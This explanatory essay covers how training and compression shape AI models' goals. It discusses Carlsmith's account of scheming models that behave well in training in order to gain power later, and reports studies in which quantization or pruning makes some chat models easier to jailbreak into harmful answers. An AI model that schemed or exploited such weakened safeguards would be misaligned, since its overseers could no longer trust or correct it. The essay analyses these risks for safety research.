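A proxy can save computation even when it takes more space to describe. Working out how each action affects the intended goal takes time, and a model that values a few good proxies for their own sake can skip that work, just as an animal that enjoys food need not calculate how eating affects reproduction. Hubinger and colleagues described this as work that training does in advance. A model with a roughly correct proxy may still do better in training than one with the intended goal if it can use the time saved to plan better.

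A penalty on computing time therefore makes a model less likely to search for actions by itself, but makes a proxy goal more likely if the model does search. A penalty on length favours search and also favours whichever suitable goal is shortest. Developers can't make goals safe just by choosing one penalty over the other.

The order in which a model learns may matter too. To pursue the intended goal through a proxy, a model needs to know how its actions affect the proxy and how the proxy affects the intended goal. Knowing how the proxy affects the goal is of little use until the model knows how to affect the proxy. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected a model to become good at pursuing proxies first, and perhaps to pursue the intended goal later. Further training could correct the proxy, but only if the training tasks include cases where the proxy and the intended goal require different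 actions.

The same condition applies to the rare parts of a goal. Suppose a developer trains the chess robot in tournament halls that never catch fire. A clause about spectators' lives then adds no reward, and a penalty on large weights can slowly erase it. If a weight used only for that clause shrinks by one part in 100,000 at each training step, less than a ten-thousandth of it will remain after a million steps. In effect, training sets p to zero because it never included a fire. A real network probably has few weights that serve one clause alone, and a weight also used for other decisions would survive.

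Training can also remove a value that does affect a model's behavior in training. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by Joe Carlsmith, describes a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins in each round of training. The model wants gold things, but it also has some curiosity, which it sometimes follows even when that means collecting less gold. Carlsmith suggested that training could delete the curiosity and leave only the desire for gold with a fairly small change, which would raise the reward. The model's own concern for curiosity would not influence the change. He considered this outcome comparatively benign because his main worry was a schemer, a model that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later.

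### How much a shorter goal would save

One argument for expecting schemers is that almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so a schemer's goal can be very simple. A model that wants exactly what its developers reward may need a more complicated goal. Carlsmith distinguished two reasons training might favour the simpler goal. It might leave more weights free for earning reward, or training might favour simplicity even when it doesn't increase reward.

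If only reward matters, the saving from simplifying a large model's goal is probably tiny. A model trained on human text already represents many concepts, so its goal may only need to point to the right ones. If it has a billion concepts, pointing to one takes 30 bits, or about four weights at one byte each. A goal that combines a hundred concepts takes 3,000 bits, or 375 weights. In a model with a trillion weights, replacing the hundred-concept goal with a one-concept goal would free fewer than four weights in ten billion. Even a goal as long as Claude's constitution, written into the weights as plain text, would take up only one weight in five million.

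This calculation assumes that the model would have learned the concepts anyway. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that early humans could not have inferred the existence of DNA from anything they saw, so to care directly about spreading their genes, they would have needed an inborn description of what genes are. An AI trained on biology textbooks doesn't need one. But it would need to store more if its goal depended on distinctions that were useful for nothing else, such as exactly which customs of a defunct chess club to preserve.

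If training favours simplicity for its own sake, even a saving of a few weights could decide between goals that earn equal reward. Carlsmith was unsure how much importance to give such a preference. He compared the problem to predicting which house someone will buy when you know they are looking very hard for the cheapest one but also have other preferences you don't understand. He would base his prediction on the price, which is the equivalent of reward in training.

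Carlsmith also thought that discussions of this subject were often vague about what simplicity meant. Evan Hubinger measures it by the length of the program you would get by rewriting what the network does in an ordinary programming language. That length depends on the language, and a goal that is short in Python may not be easy for a neural network to represent. It is also unclear whether a network stores its values in a separate part that training could simplify. Carlsmith considered that a model might be a tangle of habits, impulses and patterns of attention instead of a planner with a separate goal. Training would then have to change much of the tangle to give the model a new goal, and could more easily improve the model's existing habits.

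A schemer has to work out, at least some of the time, whether good behaviour still serves its plans, which makes it slower than a model that simply wants to do its task. He thought this outweighs the advantage of a shorter goal, so together speed and length count slightly against scheming. He was inclined to think that both are too small to matter. They may matter more early in training, an idea he got from Paul Christiano, because a weak model has fewer useful weights and less reasoning to spare.

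Training may be able to rule out unwanted goals even if they vastly outnumber the wanted ones. Carlsmith imagined 2¹⁰⁰ goals that lead to scheming for every one that doesn't. If each training step can rule out half the remaining goals, a hundred extra steps would be enough to overcome those odds, and large models may go through more than a million. But this works only if the goals earn different rewards. More training won't separate the robot that values spectators' lives from the one that doesn't if they behave identically in every hall where they train.

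*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removes weights that contribute to harmful answers and compares the fall in harm with the loss of general ability. It reports that, for the same loss of ability, harm falls more in models with alignment training, which teaches them to behave as their developers intend. Alignment training therefore seems to concentrate the ability to produce harmful answers in fewer weights. However, the paper doesn't measure the length of a goal, and a model can store a behaviour compactly without having a simple goal.

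### What happens when developers shrink a model

Developers shrink models for reasons unrelated to the models' goals, such as fitting them on a phone. One method is quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. A model with three billion weights takes up about 6 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is too much for many phones, but about 1.5 GB at 4 bits. Developers can also prune a model by setting some of its weights to zero, typically those that seem to contribute least.

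Deleting a 0.2 MB goal would account for almost none of the gigabytes saved by compressing a model, so any harm to the model's values is a side effect of shrinking the rest of it. Developers often check whether the compressed model is still capable but assume that it will still refuse the same requests.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested that assumption on three chat models with three or four billion weights. In one test, each model received a harmful request and the opening words of a compliant reply, and Kaya recorded whether it kept complying. In the other, each model received a jailbreak prompt, which disguises a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, and wrote the reply from the start. The table shows the change in the share of compliant replies, in percentage points, when 4-bit copies replaced the originals.

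| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | −10.3 | +3.8 | −2.3 |
| Reply already begun | 0.0 | −1.6 | +6.2 |

Only the rise of 6.2 points and the fall of 10.3 points were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The smaller Qwen model could be pushed into harmful answers on 24.2 per cent of requests, up from 18.0. Llama became harder to jailbreak, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. These figures come from an AI judge that missed many harmful replies. When Kaya labelled a sample by hand, the estimated rise for the smaller Qwen model was 19.4 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33.

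Rounding to 8 bits changed the judge's verdict on 3 to 10 per cent of requests in the first test, but the changes were in both directions and the overall rates stayed almost the same. A single example of a model refusing a request at full precision and accepting it at 4 bits is therefore weak evidence. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives one such example, in which a small Qwen model wrote a phishing message only after quantization.

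Kaya also checked whether any errors of the same size would have the same effect. Random errors as large as the rounding errors shifted the models' behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the direction of the estimated shift, and adding half of them made Llama comply 5.8 points less often. The change depended on which errors rounding produced. Two copies of the smaller Qwen model both used five bits per weight, counting overhead, but only one copy's behaviour changed.

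This is poor evidence for a general push towards simpler values. If quantization removed complicated values first, it should have weakened refusals fairly consistently, yet Llama refused more. *Silent Alarm* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which quantization sometimes weakened refusals and sometimes strengthened them. Kaya cites an audit of 66 quantized variants that found that no method was consistently the safest. In another audit Kaya cites, several methods, some using only two or three bits per weight, changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while one popular 4-bit format never changed them by more than 3.

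Coarser rounding does seem to damage a model's avoidance of stereotypes more predictably. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) describes tests of three models on questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. At three bits per weight, between 6 and 21 per cent of the questions that had shown no bias at full precision produced some stereotyped answers. The models also answered "unknown" 17.4 per cent less often. To answer "unknown", a model has to suppress an easier answer, and its ability to do so may depend on small differences between weights.

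Compression appears most likely to change judgements that a model holds weakly. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a comparison of 50 quantized models in which up to 21 per cent of answers switched between biased and unbiased. Answers the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. So a long but firmly held value may survive quantization better than a short one held weakly. The paper also cites work by Dutta and colleagues in which 5 to 13.6 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2 per cent. A developer who looks only at average accuracy would miss most of these changes.

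Pruning is closer to deleting part of a goal, because it removes some weights completely. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei et al., 2024) traced the safety behaviour of chat models to a small share of their weights, so a developer could lose that behaviour while keeping nearly all of the model. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* reports that pruning 10 or 20 per cent of the weights of small models severely weakened their safety training, whereas quantization had a more gradual effect. The pruning method removed the smallest weights, and the paper attributes the damage to some of these having supported safe behaviour.

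A pruning rule of this kind makes the same mistake as an agent that judges a clause by how often it has used it. A small weight may contribute little to ordinary answers and still decide a rare one. But the evidence that safety depends on a few identifiable parts is mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identified 30 components that seemed critical to refusals in models that handle both images and text. In models with half their weights already removed, disabling those 30 left 32.5 per cent of responses as coherent refusals, while disabling components at random left 32.6 per cent. Refusals in these models seem to depend on many parts of the model, and they broke down abruptly when pruning rose from 30 to 50 per cent of the weights. Some of the failures were incoherent output, which suggests a general loss of ability more than a change of values.

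Careful pruning can make a model safer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) presents a method that searches for the weights responsible for unsafe output and removes them. The method reduced the share of unsafe responses from 24.2 to 4.33 per cent for one Mistral model and from 15.8 to 3.83 per cent for another, while preserving overall usefulness. In a test on a different model, removing 3 per cent of the weights in a single uniform pass cut a usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70 and improved safety only modestly. The result depends on which weights developers remove and what they measure when choosing those weights.

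Compression limits how much a model can store, and it tends to preserve whatever the remaining weights support strongly. It doesn't select for goals that can be described briefly, evaluated with little computation or achieved easily. Developers can change what survives by measuring it. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* suggests adding simulated rounding errors during alignment training, so that the model learns behaviour that survives them, or retraining the smaller copy on a few ambiguous questions. Kaya recommends comparing every compressed copy with its original, which requires keeping the original.

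### When agents with costly values compete

Bostrom raised a different worry in a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution. Agents who spend resources on what makes life worth living, such as play, art and friendship, might lose out to agents who spend everything on surviving and multiplying. These values could then disappear without anyone giving them up, because the agents who held them would control a smaller and smaller share of the world.

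Even a small drain on resources can have this effect if it slows growth. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One reinvests all its gains and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other uses a tenth of its gains for art and friendship and grows by 9 per cent. The first group has about 2.5 times as much as the second after a century, and about 96 times as much after five centuries.

Carl Shulman replied in 2012 that agents with good values need not accept that disadvantage while they are competing. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to colonize an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost exactly as fast as the Locusts and start creating happy lives after reaching the most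 distant galaxies they could.

During the expansion, their values would use up only the space needed to carry the instructions. Shulman expected the fastest method to be self-replicating probes, which travel to a star, build more probes there and send them on. Each probe would already have to carry an AI, astronomical maps and a vast store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data. Adding directives to create happy lives later might increase the data by one part in a billion, or a gigabyte per exabyte, which is more than the size of the human genome.

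The effect on speed would be smaller still, because a probe also needs engines, fuel, shielding and factories. If these outweigh the data storage a thousand to one, the extra data adds only a trillionth to the probe's mass. Shulman supposed that it would slow the probe by the same fraction:

10¹⁰ light-years × 10⁻¹² = 0.01 light-years

After the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind and, at close to the speed of light, would arrive less than four days late. Random differences in the distances between stars would matter far more. The directives could be even shorter if they told the probe only to obey orders sent later, but the probe would then need a reliable way to recognize those orders.

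The result depends on the reachable universe being finite. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies more than some billions of light-years away are receding too fast for any probe to reach, so the race ends while the gap is still negligible. If reachable galaxies went on forever, even a speed difference of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, the slower probes would be a trillion light-years behind, and the faster ones could surround them and take nearly everything beyond.

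Shulman's tiny penalty comes from storing a value, whereas Bostrom was concerned with the resources used to pursue one. An agent has to store its values throughout the race, and can postpone pursuing them only if they allow it to wait. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible over all time can expand first and create the lives later, but someone who wants people alive today to have enough leisure can't wait. Such competition therefore puts little pressure on goals just for being long to describe. It favours goals whose pursuit either helps an agent to expand or can wait until the race is over.

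One reader of Shulman's argument agreed that waiting could work for civilizations patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else and pursue their own aims only after the frontier had moved on. Shulman thought it would be easier to build such patience into a probe than to find it in a person. Another reader asked whether a civilization could keep what it had gained. If attackers have the advantage, the Eudaimonians might have to keep putting resources into weapons after the expansion ends, and the time for happy lives might never come.

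### Rivals who want nothing else

If everyone in a race would prefer to waste less, they have a reason to agree on limits. Carlsmith, in later work on whether good values can survive competition, stressed that such agreements don't help against a "Locust", an agent that values expansion for its own sake. Two civilizations that want galaxies for different purposes would both gain by agreeing not to burn them as fuel. A Locust would gain nothing from that agreement, because it wants to burn a galaxy if doing so gets it to the next one slightly sooner. A competitor that plans to use the galaxy later must either match the Locust's waste or fall behind.

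How much this matters depends on whether burning so many resources brings extra speed, and on whether defenders have the advantage in space. One commenter on Carlsmith's argument put the chance that defenders have the advantage at about 80 per cent, and estimated that letting Locusts compete freely would lose roughly a fifth of the value of the future. Both figures are guesses about technology that doesn't exist, but they illustrate how the expected loss can be large even if good values would probably survive.

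Shulman's reply is a specific case of what Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019. The assumption is that people can copy whatever strategy an AI with other values would use to gain influence, and so keep roughly the share of influence they started with. The name comes from a proof about certain games, in which the first player can adopt any winning strategy the second player might have. Christiano was interested in flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which its owners can later spend on whatever they value.

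He also listed ways the assumption could fail, and several of them favour goals that are easy to evaluate. People can more easily build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals whose results are easy to check. Suppose one client wants an AI to make money and another wants it to make a town a better place to live. The first client can use a bank balance to score the AI's decisions every day. The second may have to wait years and then ask thousands of residents, who will disagree with each other. In the same time, the first client will collect far more feedback for training and will probably have a more capable AI.

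The second client could respond by having the AI make money first and spend it on the town later. This is Shulman's strategy on a smaller scale, and it works as long as the client keeps the original aim. But people who pursue an easy measure for years can come to value it for its own sake, as in Nguyen's cases of value capture, and an institution may have replaced most of its founders by the time it is ready to spend.

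Shorter goals have an advantage when many agents need to cooperate. A group can state an agreement to maximize profit in one sentence, while a group that cares about fairness, tradition and the countryside has to negotiate how much of each to give up. Members also need to tell whether their partners are keeping the agreement, which is easier if the shared goal leaves little room for interpretation.

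Some human values also depend on particular people staying alive. If an agent's goal is to do what certain people decide after long reflection, it has to protect them during the competition, because nobody else can tell it how to use the resources it wins. A rival whose only goal is to expand doesn't have to protect anyone. It can move its hardware to wherever energy is cheapest and let the old site become uninhabitable. It can also threaten to harm those people, and the other agent can't make an equivalent threat.

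Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require strong limits on competition from agents that value only growth. The obvious way to impose these limits is to stop anyone from creating such agents or to keep the agents from becoming powerful. He found this alarming too, since an authority able to enforce such limits everywhere could also suppress experiments, dissent and new ideas about what is good. The authority would have to act on some description of which values to protect, and if that description left out a value, the authority would become a greater threat to that value than competition.
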